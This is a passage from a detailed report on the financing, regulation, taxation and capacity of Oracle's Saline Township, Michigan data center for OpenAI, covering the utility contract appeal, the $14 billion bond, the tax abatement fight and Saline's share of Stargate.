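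The dispute over collateral is about what happens if Green Chile cannot pay. The MPSC accepted a guarantee from Oracle, with a letter of credit if Oracle's credit rating makes one necessary. Six weeks earlier, it had refused to let Consumers Energy, another Michigan utility, accept parent-company guarantees as standard collateral from data centers, and had required cash or a letter of credit. Oracle's guarantee is valuable while Oracle is sound, but it would be least useful if Oracle were in financial trouble, which is what worries the critics most.

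The MPSC has continued to defend its approval. In January 2026, a spokesperson said the order required the strongest consumer protections of any data center power contract in the country, according to Davidson (2026).

### The appeal

Nessel and the environmental groups first asked the MPSC to reconsider. It refused on March 27, 2026, partly on the ground that they had never been parties to the case. They were not parties because the MPSC had decided the case without a hearing.

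Nessel then appealed to the Michigan Court of Appeals in April, and the groups filed their own appeal. In their August 6 briefs, both sought to overturn the approval. Nessel asked the court to send the contracts back to the MPSC for a contested case (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval of DTE’s Saline Data Center*, 2026).

The parties disagree about what it means for a contract not to increase the cost of service. The MPSC relies on a 1997 Court of Appeals decision about an earlier special contract. It reads that decision as allowing approval without a hearing as long as rates do not rise immediately, even if the utility is likely to ask for more money later. The groups reply that DTE has already said it will include the cost of the substation in its rates, so the increase is not speculative. They add that the 1997 court deferred to the MPSC's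 interpretation of the law, a practice that the Michigan Supreme Court ended in 2008.

The August briefs are the latest reported step, and no ruling was known by early December 2026. On October 30 Nessel also challenged the approval of DTE's contracts for a Google data center, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Challenges MPSC Approval of DTE’s Google Data Center Contracts* (2026).

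Winning the appeal would not necessarily stop the Saline campus. The MPSC could hold the hearing and approve the same contracts again, perhaps with better collateral or fewer redactions. But its major cases usually take about ten months, and a new one could overlap with the 2027 schedule for connecting the campus.

### Grid power or gas on site

In Shackelford County, Texas, the Stargate partners chose to generate electricity on site from natural gas. They first planned to do the same in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, with two separate gas-fired systems. Epoch AI explains that on-site gas lets developers avoid long waits for a grid connection, probably at a higher cost.

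DTE offered Saline full power by December 2027, and the MPSC approved the contracts in seven weeks. In April 2026, Epoch expected all three campuses to be complete in the fourth quarter of 2028. If DTE keeps to its schedule, full grid power will be available at Saline about a year before the campus can use all of it. On-site gas generation may have been necessary in Texas and New Mexico, but nothing in these dates suggests that the Saline campus would have been finished sooner with it.

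The costs are harder to compare because the companies have not published a full price for electricity at any of the three sites. Saline's fixed charges could come to about $470 million a year, not including fuel and energy. That figure combines the minimum payments with the estimated cost of the batteries and ignores market income. Using grid power saves Oracle and its landlord a good deal of money at the start, because they do not have to build a power plant and DTE raises most of the money for the substation. The saving helps a company that also has to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips.

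In return, Oracle is more exposed to utility regulators. The MPSC can change the D11 rate during the contract, and the state's renewable energy rules affect the cost of serving the campus. Oracle cannot switch electricity suppliers before the contract ends. An on-site gas plant avoids much of this, but it needs air permits and a reliable fuel supply, and permit and power problems have delayed other campuses.

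The Saline data center also has to give up power before DTE's other customers in an emergency. The MPSC says Michigan has had no forced cutoffs from a lack of generating capacity since MISO's energy market began, so the risk has been small. The risk could grow as more data centers connect to the same grid.

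## December 2025 to July 2026: paying for the buildings and the chips

On December 17, 2025, the day before the MPSC approved Saline's electricity contracts, the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl Capital would not invest in the campus. Blue Owl, an investment firm, had been the main backer of Oracle's largest American data centers, according to Business Recorder. Related Digital needed four more months to raise $16 billion, which covers only the campus itself. Oracle has to fund the chips separately.

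### Did Blue Owl walk away?

Blue Owl would have arranged about $10 billion of financing and added a large equity stake, according to W.Media's *Oracle scrambles to calm nerves after stocks fall* (2025). Equity is the owners' money, which takes the first losses if a project fails. In its other Oracle deals, Blue Owl typically set up a company to own the data center and lease it to Oracle.

The Financial Times's sources said that lenders wanted stricter terms for the lease and the debt because of Oracle's heavy spending and growing borrowings (Wang, 2025, *Funding stalls for Oracle’s Michigan datacenter as Blue Owl bows out*). W.Media also cited the risk of construction delays. These explanations come from unnamed people close to the talks, not from a statement by Blue Owl.

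Oracle disputed the story. Its spokesperson, Michael Egbert, told Michigan Public (2025) that Related Digital had chosen "the best equity partner from a competitive group of options", and that the partner was not Blue Owl. He also said that the final equity negotiations were on schedule. Bloomberg's *Oracle Says Blue Owl Not in Michigan Deal, Talks on Track* (2025) repeated this. Oracle's shares still fell nearly 4% that morning.

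The two accounts overlap, since a developer can choose a rival because the first investor's terms have become worse, and each side can then say that it made the decision. Bisnow's *Related, Oracle Finalizing $16B Data Center Financing Deal* gives some support to Oracle's claim of a competition. It reports that Blackstone paused its talks when the township refused the rezoning and resumed them after the settlement, so Blackstone was already considering the project in the autumn, well before the news about Blue Owl.

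Oracle's assurance about the schedule looks weaker. In late January, other investors had balked at the risks and Blackstone was considering lending to the project as well as buying equity, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone Weighs Bigger Role for Oracle’s Michigan Data Center* (2026). Bank of America was trying to raise $14 billion of debt. Asianet Newsable reported that Oracle, Bank of America and Related Digital again said the financing was going as planned. But Bank of America did not sell the debt until April 24, a week after the date in its terms document.

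### What Related Digital raised in April

Related Digital (2026) announced on April 24 that it had secured financing for a $16 billion campus, and the deal closed on April 30. Blackstone's funds provided about $2 billion in equity. Another $14 billion came from "7.500% senior secured notes due 2045", which are a kind of bond. "Secured" means that the holders have a claim on the property if the borrower defaults, and "senior" means that they are repaid before lower-ranking creditors.

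This debt is called a project bond because the borrower owns only the Saline campus. Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo and Crédit Agricole handled the sale, according to Paul Hastings. The banks sold the notes privately, and only large institutions can buy them.

Barbuscia, Mutua and Wong, citing unnamed sources, reported in *Oracle data centre US$16 bil financing gets over the line* that PIMCO bought about $10 billion of the notes. Greenberg Traurig (2026), PIMCO's law firm, confirmed that PIMCO-managed funds were the biggest buyer but did not give an amount.

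Related Digital, the developer, seems to have put in very little of its own money. The terms document gave a total of $16.3 billion, about 15% of it equity, according to GMT8 Press (2026). That is about $2.4 billion of equity, though subtracting the notes from the total gives $2.3 billion. After Blackstone's $2 billion, Related Digital's share would be roughly $300–450 million, or 2–3% of the project. Blackstone's figure is rounded, so this is only an estimate.

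Blackstone also invested half of what it first considered, according to Bisnow, which implies an earlier figure of about $4 billion. Lenders do not seem to have made up the difference, because Bank of America's target for the debt was $14 billion in January and it sold that amount in April. Perhaps the earlier figure included the loan that Blackstone was considering. An equity stake of about 15% gives the noteholders a fairly thin cushion. If the campus were worth 20% less than it cost, the property alone would not cover the debt.

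### Why the notes depend on Oracle's lease

The noteholders are therefore relying mainly on the rent that Oracle Corporation guarantees. Bisnow, citing Bloomberg, reported that lenders demanded changes to the lease so that Oracle would have to pay even if it did not use all the capacity. Without that change, a fall in OpenAI's demand could have reduced the income available to repay the debt. The lease is private, but lenders presumably got most of what they wanted, since the deal went ahead.

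The notes run for 19.5 years. The property company pays only interest for the first six years and then repays the principal over 13 years, according to The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world's biggest bond fund*. Repayment of the principal would begin in about spring 2032, and OpenAI's five-year contract with Oracle could end the same year. If the reported dates are right, noteholders will still be owed the whole $14 billion at about the time OpenAI's known commitment ends. They need Oracle to keep paying rent for 13 years after that, whether or not OpenAI renews its contract.

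The Next Web described the notes as a loan against one facility's cash flows rather than against Oracle's creditworthiness. The campus is legally the security, but nearly all of its cash comes from Oracle under a guaranteed lease, so repayment still depends mostly on Oracle. An investor who doubted Oracle would have little reason to buy the notes, other than the chance that the campus could find another tenant.

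The lease also leaves some risks with the noteholders. A tenant normally starts paying rent when the landlord hands over a building, so a long construction delay could leave the property company owing interest before it has enough income to pay it. The notes would mature in about October 2045, roughly eight months after the first term of the electricity contract ends. Oracle's subsidiary would probably have to extend that contract for the campus to keep operating until the debt is repaid.

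PIMCO also helped finance a $29 billion Meta data center in Louisiana. Meta can leave that lease early, but it must then reimburse investors for certain losses if the data center's value falls below a threshold, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026), which republished a Bloomberg article. At Saline, PIMCO instead insisted on debt that matched the length of Oracle's lease. Both methods make the technology company bear much of the risk that nobody will want the buildings later.

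### Why a bond replaced a construction loan

Bank of America first planned to raise the $14 billion as a construction loan. Banks often lend for a few years while a developer builds, and the developer then repays them with longer-term debt. This is usually cheaper at the start, but the borrower has to find new lenders when the loan falls due, perhaps in a bad market. Lenders share this refinancing risk, because the borrower may not repay them on time.

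Late in 2025, PIMCO had offered to take the leading position in the debt if it was issued as a long-term bond with a higher yield. Bank of America and Related Digital preferred shorter, cheaper debt, which drew some interest from other investors. But banks had already lent billions of dollars for Oracle-linked data centers, and some were struggling to sell those loans. A bank that cannot sell its old loans has less room for new ones tied to the same tenant. Months later, Bank of America returned to PIMCO and accepted its terms, according to Advisor Perspectives.

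By April 7 the two were discussing a bond that PIMCO could partly resell, according to Bloomberg's *Pimco Said to Weigh $14 Billion Debt Deal for Oracle Data Center* (2026). Bank of America and Related Digital got one term they had asked for, a call option, which lets the borrower pay off the debt early, but PIMCO agreed to it only in a form that protected its returns. If interest rates fall or Oracle's finances improve, the property company can replace the notes with cheaper debt but would probably have to give up part of the saving.

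So the bond was the borrower's second choice. It has an advantage for the campus, though, because the property company will not need to raise $14 billion of new debt just as the buildings are finished.

### What the debt costs

The yearly interest is simple to work out:

$14 billion × 7.5% = $1.05 billion

Interest over the six interest-only years comes to $6.3 billion. If the property company then makes equal yearly payments for 13 years, each will be about $1.72 billion, including principal and interest. Total interest would be about $14.7 billion, slightly more than the amount borrowed. (This estimate covers 19 years rather than the full 19.5.) The notes sold at 98.75 cents on the dollar, so the company received $13.825 billion before fees instead of $14 billion, which raised the effective rate to about 7.65%.

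Oracle's rent has to cover these payments and leave some money for the owners. The payments are small compared with what OpenAI would pay Oracle, which is about $13 billion a year for a one-gigawatt campus at the average price in the 4.5-gigawatt contract. Interest on the notes would equal about 8% of that, and the later payments about 13%.

Rallies' *Pimco May Sell Part of Oracle’s $14B Data Center Debt*, which summarizes the terms under discussion in early April, provides the best comparison with Oracle's own debt. It put the yield on the Saline notes slightly more than one percentage point above that of Oracle's notes due in April 2040, which implies that Oracle's notes yielded about 6.4%. Although the Saline notes mature in 2045, the 2040 notes are a reasonable match because, under the repayment schedule above, the average dollar of Saline principal stays outstanding for 14 years, until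 about April 2040.

One percentage point on $14 billion is $140 million a year. For that price, Oracle avoids issuing $14 billion of bonds in its own name, when it is already one of the largest corporate borrowers in the United States. The extra interest compensates investors for the construction risk, for holding notes that are harder to sell, and for lending to a company whose only income is rent from one tenant.

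A bank loan might not have been cheaper by then. In January, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen wrote that spreads on debt for Oracle-linked data centers had reached 450 basis points, or 4.5 percentage points. Bisnow took this to mean 4.5 points above the standard rates for such projects. "Spread" usually means the margin over a benchmark interest rate, which would imply a lower total rate, although the analysts did compare the figure with the rates that borrowers below investment grade pay.

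The notes at first traded near face value, but by late July they had fallen to about 95 cents on the dollar. PIMCO's $10 billion holding would then have been worth roughly $375 million less than it paid. The property company still pays the same interest because the rate is fixed. But at 95 cents the notes yield a little over 8%, so a similar new bond would probably carry an interest rate at least half a percentage point higher than the notes Related Digital sold in April.

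### How Oracle's New Mexico campus raised its money

A few months earlier, Related Digital might have obtained financing like that of the Doña Ana County campus in New Mexico. In November 2025 about 20 banks agreed to lend roughly $18 billion to build that campus, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). Four of them, Sumitomo Mitsui, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs and MUFG, administered the loan and planned to sell parts of it to other lenders.

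Oracle will use both campuses to serve OpenAI under the same 4.5-gigawatt contract, so timing probably explains the difference in financing better than the customer does. The Doña Ana County campus got its loan before Oracle's shares fell in December and before reports that banks were struggling to sell Oracle-linked debt. Its lenders may have been among those banks, in which case the New Mexico loan made a bank loan for Saline harder to get.

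The two deals also spread the risk differently. About 20 banks shared the New Mexico loan at first, while PIMCO's funds hold about 70% of the Saline notes, a share that gave PIMCO enough power to set the terms. The New Mexico debt is larger, but it may also cover equipment for generating power on site, which Saline does not need, so the New Mexico buildings do not necessarily cost more.

The Next Web reported $72 billion of debt for the Saline campus and the campuses in New Mexico, Texas and Wisconsin. That figure is slightly too high because it includes Saline's equity. The notes alone total $70 billion: $14 billion (a fifth) for Saline, $18 billion for New Mexico, and $38 billion for Texas and Wisconsin.

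### From $4.8 billion to $43 billion

In July 2026 Saline Township considered a tax application in which Oracle put the cost of the campus at more than $43 billion. Less than a year earlier, the settlement of the zoning lawsuit had mentioned $4.8 billion. Computing equipment accounts for most of the difference.

| Figure | Where it appeared | What it seems to include |
|---|---|---|
| $4.8 billion | The 2025 settlement | An early estimate, probably for buildings only |
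| $7 billion | News reports up to January 2026 | Unclear |
| $16 billion | The April 2026 financing | The buildings and the cost of financing them |
| Over $43 billion | Oracle's tax application | Buildings and computing equipment |

The $16 billion is the easiest to interpret. According to Paul Hastings, the notes pay for the development, construction and ownership of the project.

Oracle's $43 billion figure must be broader, because the company asked for a lower tax on both real property (land and buildings) and personal property (things a business can move, such as computers). The law behind the tax break, the Michigan Legislature's *MCL Act 198 of 1974* (1974), includes buildings, machinery and equipment in its definition of industrial property.

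It is unclear what the $4.8 billion covered. It is very unlikely to have covered the full cost of even the buildings, since Vantage announced more than $15 billion that same October for its Port Washington campus, which is about the same size. The figure may have been an early estimate, or it may have left out much of the electrical and cooling equipment. ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* (2026) still described Saline as a $7 billion project in January, three months before the $16 billion financing.

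The public figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the increase is computing equipment:

- The whole increase is $43 billion − $4.8 billion = $38.2 billion.
- If Oracle counted the full $16 billion for the campus, $43 billion − $16 billion = $27 billion is left for equipment.
- That is 71% of the increase. The other $11.2 billion is the rise in the cost of the campus from $4.8 billion to $16 billion.

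But $27 billion is less than the $30–40 billion that Oracle's chief executive gave for chips and networking. A likely reason is that some of the $16 billion is not taxable property. The property company has to pay interest before it collects rent, and presumably pays it from the money it raised. Two years of interest would be $2.1 billion, and there are also fees and the cost of the land. If interest, fees and land took about $3 billion of the $16 billion, Oracle would have about $30 billion left for equipment, or nearly 80% of the increase.

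So equipment probably accounts for 70–80% of the ninefold increase that made headlines, assuming that the original $4.8 billion did not include any computers. The estimate for the buildings also rose more than threefold, but most of the $43 billion is for machines that Oracle has yet to install.

### The tax break

Oracle asked for a 50% cut in property taxes for 12 years. At a value of $43 billion, the campus would owe an average of about $294 million a year without the cut, so the cut would be worth $147 million a year, according to Bridge Michigan's *Massive data center wins local tax break* (2026). Over 12 years, that is about $1.76 billion.

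Oracle is asking for the tax break because it has to pay the taxes on both the machines and the buildings. The noteholders depend on the tax break only insofar as it affects Oracle's general ability to pay its bills.

The township had limited room to refuse a tax abatement because the settlement required it to approve one of 50% for 12 years. The settlement was a consent judgment, an agreement that a court enforces as its own order. On July 14 the board approved the abatement, but only for the first $4.8 billion of the project's value. *Saline Township board approves Oracle tax abatement* (Lee, 2026) reported that this figure came from the judgment.

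With that cap, the abatement would have saved Oracle only about $16 million a year, half of the roughly $33 million that a $4.8 billion project would owe at the same average tax rate. This is consistent with Bridge Michigan's estimate of less than $20 million. The cap would thus have kept about $130 million a year for schools and local governments, or nearly $1.6 billion over 12 years.

The cap lasted three days. Related Digital said it was examining whether the board's action was valid, and the township's attorney warned that the cap would violate the consent judgment and could lead to damages. On July 17 the board voted 5–0 to remove the cap, according to Planet Detroit (2026). The attorney evidently read the $4.8 billion as a description of the project, not a limit on the tax break. The board had some reason to read it differently, since it had agreed to give up half the taxes on a project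 apparently worth a ninth as much.

The board did keep a clawback, which lets local governments recover the abated taxes if Oracle does not finish the campus or run it for all 12 years. They can also demand repayment if the project misses other conditions, such as promised site improvements, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026). If OpenAI leaves at the end of 2032 and Oracle closes the campus, Oracle could have to repay five years of abated taxes, about $735 million, in addition to DTE's exit charge of about $1.12 billion and the rent it would still owe.

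Even with the abatement, state and local bodies would receive far more than Oracle promised in 2025, which was at least $8 million a year for local schools. Oracle would still pay $147 million a year, including $105 million for state and local education and $27 million for Washtenaw County. The earlier promise is about what a $4.8 billion project with half its taxes abated would be expected to provide, which suggests that Oracle had also left most of the computers out of its 2025 forecast.

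Oracle told WXYZ that the project would generate an average of more than $150 million a year in taxes for most of two decades (*Saline Township board delays vote on Oracle tax abatement*). This is plausible if the project's computers keep their taxable value, but computers lose value quickly, so the later revenue depends on Oracle replacing them.

It is less clear what Michigan gets for the abatement. Gardner (2026) pointed out in *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask* that the state created local abatements for manufacturers that employ many people. Related Digital forecasts 450 permanent jobs at the campus, so the tax break comes to about $327,000 a year per job, not counting construction work and jobs elsewhere in the county. Oracle and its partners had already announced the site and sold $14 billion of bonds for it before the abatement took its final form, so the extra $130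 million a year probably did not decide where they built.

Oracle also benefits from a separate state law, passed before the Saline announcement, that exempts such projects from state and local use taxes on equipment bought for use in Michigan. At the state's 6% rate, the exemption would save $1.8 billion on $30 billion of equipment if all of it qualifies, about as much as the entire property-tax abatement.

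### The challenge before the State Tax Commission

The Michigan State Tax Commission can still refuse the tax break despite the township's vote. On August 12, Kathryn Haushalter, a township resident, and the attorney Ellis Boal asked the commission to refuse it, according to Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break, an attorney argues* (2026).

Their argument is about the order of events. A township must hold a public hearing and then create an "industrial development district" before a company in that district can apply for the abatement. Saline Township announced a hearing for September 10, 2025, but after the board refused the rezoning at that meeting, the township's attorney told members they no longer needed the hearing. Boal says the township never held it, even though the later settlement required one. The board created the district on October 15. If the district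 is invalid because no hearing was held, Oracle had no right to apply for the abatement.

Normally the township could correct such a mistake by holding the hearing and starting again. Boal argues that it is too late, because an applicant must apply no later than six months after construction begins. Oracle's application lists February 6, 2026, as the start date for the work, so on Boal's reading the deadline for a new application was about August 6, six days before the letter reached the commission.

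The video of the September meeting supports Boal's account of that night. It does not show whether the township held a hearing afterward. It is also unclear whether the commission would treat the lack of a hearing as disqualifying when a court order required the township to create the district and approve the abatement. An attorney assisting the township declined to comment because he had not received the letter, and Oracle did not respond. No decision by the commission was known by early December 2026.

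If the commission rejects the application, Oracle would pay about $147 million more a year in taxes. That is a large sum for local schools, but only about a seventh of the yearly interest on the notes, and it is unlikely to stop a $43 billion project.

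## March to August 2026: how large a part of the plan Saline is

Saline will provide about a sixth of the capacity that Oracle is building for OpenAI. The plan came to depend more on Saline in March 2026, when OpenAI gave up an expansion at Abilene. Saline's share of the capacity planned for OpenAI at all American sites was only slightly less than a sixth until August, when OpenAI leased a campus in Ohio eight times Saline's size. That lease cut the share by half.

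### Epoch AI's count of the seven sites

On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI published a survey of all seven American Stargate sites. It finds data centers through company announcements, news reports and other databases, then studies satellite images, permits and regulatory filings. The images are good evidence of construction progress but less useful for judging the final size of a campus still mostly bare ground. At Saline, a March image showed foundation work for one building, and Epoch's figure for the whole campus matches the DTE contract.

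The April survey gives facility power for all seven sites. Epoch's newer pages on six of them give IT power instead.

| Site | Facility power, April (GW) | IT power, latest (MW) | Power source | Completion expected in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | 824 | On-site gas and grid | Q3 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | 1,400 | On-site gas | Q4 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | 1,750 | On-site gas, later changed to fuel cells | Q4 2028 |
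| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | 902 | Grid | Q4 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | 988 | Grid | Q4 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | 857 | On-site, type unknown | Q4 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | No newer figure | Grid | Unknown |

The April column adds up to 9.6 GW if Lordstown reaches its upper limit. That is close to OpenAI's 10 GW target for Stargate and slightly below New York City's peak demand of about 11 GW.

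The biggest change since April is in New Mexico. Ten days after the survey, Oracle announced that fuel cells from Bloom Energy would power the campus there, according to its *AI Data Centers*. Fuel cells make electricity through a chemical reaction instead of by burning fuel. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* now lists up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells and 1.75 GW of IT power. Since 2.45 divided by 1.4 is exactly 1.75, Epoch seems to have calculated the IT power from the power supply, as it did at Saline.

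The completion date shared by five sites does not come from five independent construction forecasts. For Saline, Epoch AI took the month when DTE is due to supply full power, December 2027, and added a year because Oracle's subsidiary can delay by that long. The one-year gap between full power and a finished campus is therefore Epoch's allowance for delay, and Saline could be ready sooner. The New Mexico date is a permit date plus a year. For Milam County, similar projects suggested completion around the start of 2028, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* moved the date to the end of that year because delays are more likely than early finishes.

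The evidence for the dates is better at the other two sites, Port Washington and Shackelford County. An environmental analysis filed for Port Washington supports the date in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* uses state construction filings for each of the ten buildings and allows six months to fit out each one, which would have the first running in August 2027 and the last in November 2028.

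### Saline's share of the seven sites

Saline is the third-largest of the seven sites, after Doña Ana County and Shackelford County, and about 10% larger than Port Washington. Its share of the total depends more on which sites are counted than on the unit of measurement.

| Total | Facility power, April | IT power, latest | Computing, latest (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's four campuses after Abilene | 1.4 of 6.9 GW = 20% | 0.99 of 5.04 GW = 20% | 2.9 of 14.2 million = 20% |
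| All five Oracle campuses | 1.4 of 8.1 GW = 17% | 0.99 of 5.86 GW = 17% | 2.9 of 15.3 million = 19% |
| All seven sites | 1.4 of 9.6 GW = 15% | 0.99 of 6.94 GW = 14% | 2.9 of 18.1 million = 16% |

(The last row takes Lordstown at its upper limit and converts its power with the usual ratio of 1.4.)

Saline counts for slightly more in the last column, computing, because Abilene has older chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power there, compared with about 2,900 at Saline. But Epoch uses nearly the same figure as Saline's for Doña Ana County, Port Washington and Milam County, since it expects all of them to open at the end of 2028. The computing column therefore mostly repeats the power column, with an added assumption about future chips.

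That assumption matters if Saline opens early. Epoch expects the first Shackelford building, due in August 2027, to have only 2,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt. If Oracle filled Saline with similar equipment, the campus would have about 2.2 million H100-equivalents instead of 2.9 million. OpenAI would get the computing power sooner but about a quarter less of it, at least until Oracle replaced the machines.

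Epoch estimates a cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power at every site, so its cost estimates don't help distinguish the sites. Its estimate for Saline is $37.4 billion, well below the "more than $43 billion" in Oracle's tax application. Industry executives have put the cost of a gigawatt at around $50 billion, according to Reuters.

### Do four campuses fill a 4.5-gigawatt contract?

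Oracle's four campuses after Abilene will have 6.9 GW of facility power between them, about half as much again as the 4.5 GW it agreed to supply. If the contract refers to IT power, as Vantage's October 2025 release suggested, much of the difference disappears. Applying Shackelford County's ratio of IT power to facility power to all four campuses gives:

6.9 GW × (1.4 ÷ 2.0) = 4.83 GW

That is only 7% above the contract. Epoch's newer site figures add up to 5.04 GW, or 12% above it.

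Even this surplus may not exist, because the New Mexico figure could be too high. Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier* lists 2.58 GW of gross power capacity for the Shackelford campus, well above the 2 GW that Epoch thinks the site needs. Shackelford has no public plans to connect to the grid, so it presumably needs spare generators for breakdowns and maintenance. The New Mexico campus will also run on its own power system. If its 2.45 GW of fuel cells includes a similar reserve, it can support about 1.33 GW of IT power, not 1.75 GW. The four campuses would then total 4.62 GW, within 3% of the contract.

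Saline therefore looks necessary. Without it, the other three campuses would provide 4.05 GW on Epoch's figures, or about 3.6 GW with the lower New Mexico estimate. Oracle would have to find the rest elsewhere or deliver less than 4.5 GW, which the words "up to" in the September 2025 announcement may allow. Each of the other three campuses looks necessary for the same reason. Saline accounts for about 22% of the contracted capacity.

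### Why OpenAI dropped the Abilene expansion

This margin would have been wider if OpenAI had gone ahead with the 600 MW expansion near Abilene. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled* reports that Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Crusoe had been discussing since mid-2025 how to expand the site from about 1.2 GW to 2.0 GW. That 0.8 GW increase roughly matches the 600 MW figure if the 600 MW was IT power, since multiplying it by 1.4 gives 840 MW of facility power.

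On March 6, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the talks had failed because of difficult financing terms and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its capacity needs. Other coverage pointed to a winter storm that had damaged liquid-cooling equipment and shut several buildings for days. The Information reported that the "real reason" was that power for the expansion was about a year away, by which time Nvidia would be selling its next-generation Vera Rubin chips. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* found this explanation persuasive, because the expansion would have left OpenAI paying for a building full of outdated Blackwell chips.

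The chip argument is weaker than it sounds, because a building that gets electricity in 2027 can hold chips made in 2027, unless Oracle had already ordered Blackwell hardware or designed the building around it. The year's wait alone is a more convincing reason, particularly for a customer short of computing power. It could also explain the trouble with financing, since lenders would have to wait longer for rent.

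Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, wrote publicly that the company had considered expanding Abilene further but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations".

Oracle called the news reports "false and incorrect", but it responded to a different point, saying that two Abilene buildings were running and that it had completed the leasing for the 4.5 GW commitment. Both statements can be true even though the expansion fell through, because the companies had never finalized the expansion lease. A Bloomberg journalist also separated the two, saying that the expansion was off but the 4.5 GW agreement was on track, with other sites announced, including one near Detroit.

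No company has named the campus that will get the 600 MW. w.media's *Did Oracle and OpenAI scrap Texas data center expansion plans?*, citing Reuters, reported that the capacity would go to another Stargate campus. Saline is unlikely to get extra buildings, because its electricity contract fixes the load at 1,383 MW.

But Saline may have taken the expansion's place in the contract. The three Oracle campuses announced in September 2025 come to 4.05 GW of IT power on Epoch's latest figures. Adding 600 MW at Abilene would have made 4.65 GW, enough to fill the order without Michigan. When OpenAI dropped the expansion, it needed Saline or something like it. (With the lower New Mexico estimate, the September sites would have fallen slightly short even with the expansion.)

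Nvidia reportedly paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the space and tried to bring in Meta, to keep out chips from its rival AMD. On March 27 Crusoe announced that it would put up two buildings and a 900 MW power plant for Microsoft next to the campus (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*). The whole complex will reach 2.1 GW, but Microsoft's part should not be counted in Stargate's total.

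### The 10-gigawatt lease in Ohio

On August 17, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement for about 8 GW of IT power at the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Pike County, southern Ohio, on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary that is also building in Milam County, will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, with no announced role for Oracle.

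Headlines gave the campus's size as 10 GW. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026) describes a 10 GW data center where OpenAI will be the customer for 8 GW of IT power. The 8 GW should be compared with Saline's 988 MW, and the 10 GW with its 1,383 MW.

Nvidia will supply all the AI computing equipment and invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. It will also provide credit support for the land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 GW of IT power, with an option to cover the other 3.75 GW. If OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy cannot find another tenant, Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover the loss in the site's value, up to $105 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). At Saline, Oracle protects investors against a similar loss of demand by guaranteeing the rent.

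The lease does not overlap with Milam County. SB Energy's prospectus, which Renaissance Capital reproduces, lists Milam County and PORTS-Pike as separate campuses, each with OpenAI as the customer. SB Energy's third campus, Cosmos, is in Travis County, Texas, and serves SoftBank, according to Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026). PORTS-Pike is also separate from Lordstown, the other Ohio site.

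The planned Milam County campus in Texas has probably shrunk by more than a third. In January 2026, when OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy, OpenAI chose the company to build a 1.2 GW site there (OpenAI, 2026). SB Energy now gives the site's "total capacity" as about 750 MW. It uses the same phrase for the 10 GW in Ohio, so both figures are probably facility power. Saline's share of the seven sites' facility power would barely change, at about 15%.

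Ohio makes a much bigger difference:

- In IT power, the seven sites and PORTS-Pike total 6.9 + 8 = 14.9 GW, and Saline's share is 0.99 ÷ 14.9 = 6.6%.
- In facility power, they total 9.6 + 10 = 19.6 GW, and Saline's share is 1.4 ÷ 19.6 = 7.1%.

OpenAI's August announcement does not call PORTS-Pike a Stargate site. If PORTS-Pike is a separate program, Saline is still about 15% of Stargate, but OpenAI's computing supply depends on the combined total.

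Saline's share will also take years to fall to 7%. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in Ohio in 2028, mostly using the utility AEP's existing equipment, and the rest by 2032. If every site keeps to its schedule, Saline will still make up about 13% of the combined capacity at the end of 2028.

The later phases of the Ohio plan are much less certain. Deutscher put the cost of the new power plants they need at $33 billion and the transmission lines at $4.2 billion, and OpenAI says development depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing. OpenAI will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available to lease. Saline already has $16 billion for its buildings and an approved electricity contract, and construction has begun, so a gigawatt planned there is more certain than one planned in Ohio.

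### OpenAI's other suppliers

These totals leave out the cloud capacity that OpenAI rents from Microsoft and CoreWeave, which Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* separates from the sites built for OpenAI. Microsoft's data centers serve many customers, so adding their full capacity would overstate OpenAI's.

Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* gives a broader total of about 12 GW of Nvidia computing through 2030, covering OpenAI's existing and planned commitments. Assuming Saline uses Nvidia chips, the campus would be about 8% of that total if the 12 GW is IT power, and nearly 12% if it is facility power.

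The 12 GW figure is hard to reconcile with the site totals. Stargate's seven sites would use 6.9 GW of IT power, leaving about 5 GW for Microsoft, CoreWeave, the early part of PORTS-Pike in Ohio and any other suppliers. That remainder could be right, since much of PORTS-Pike will come after 2030. But the 12 GW figure counts only one maker's chips, so anything OpenAI runs on other hardware would reduce Saline's share further.

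Public figures suggest that Saline makes up 7–12% of OpenAI's known plans, and they probably don't allow a narrower estimate. The low end uses a total that includes all of Ohio but no rented cloud capacity, while the high end uses one that includes rented Nvidia computing but stops at 2030.

### "The future of AI in the United States"

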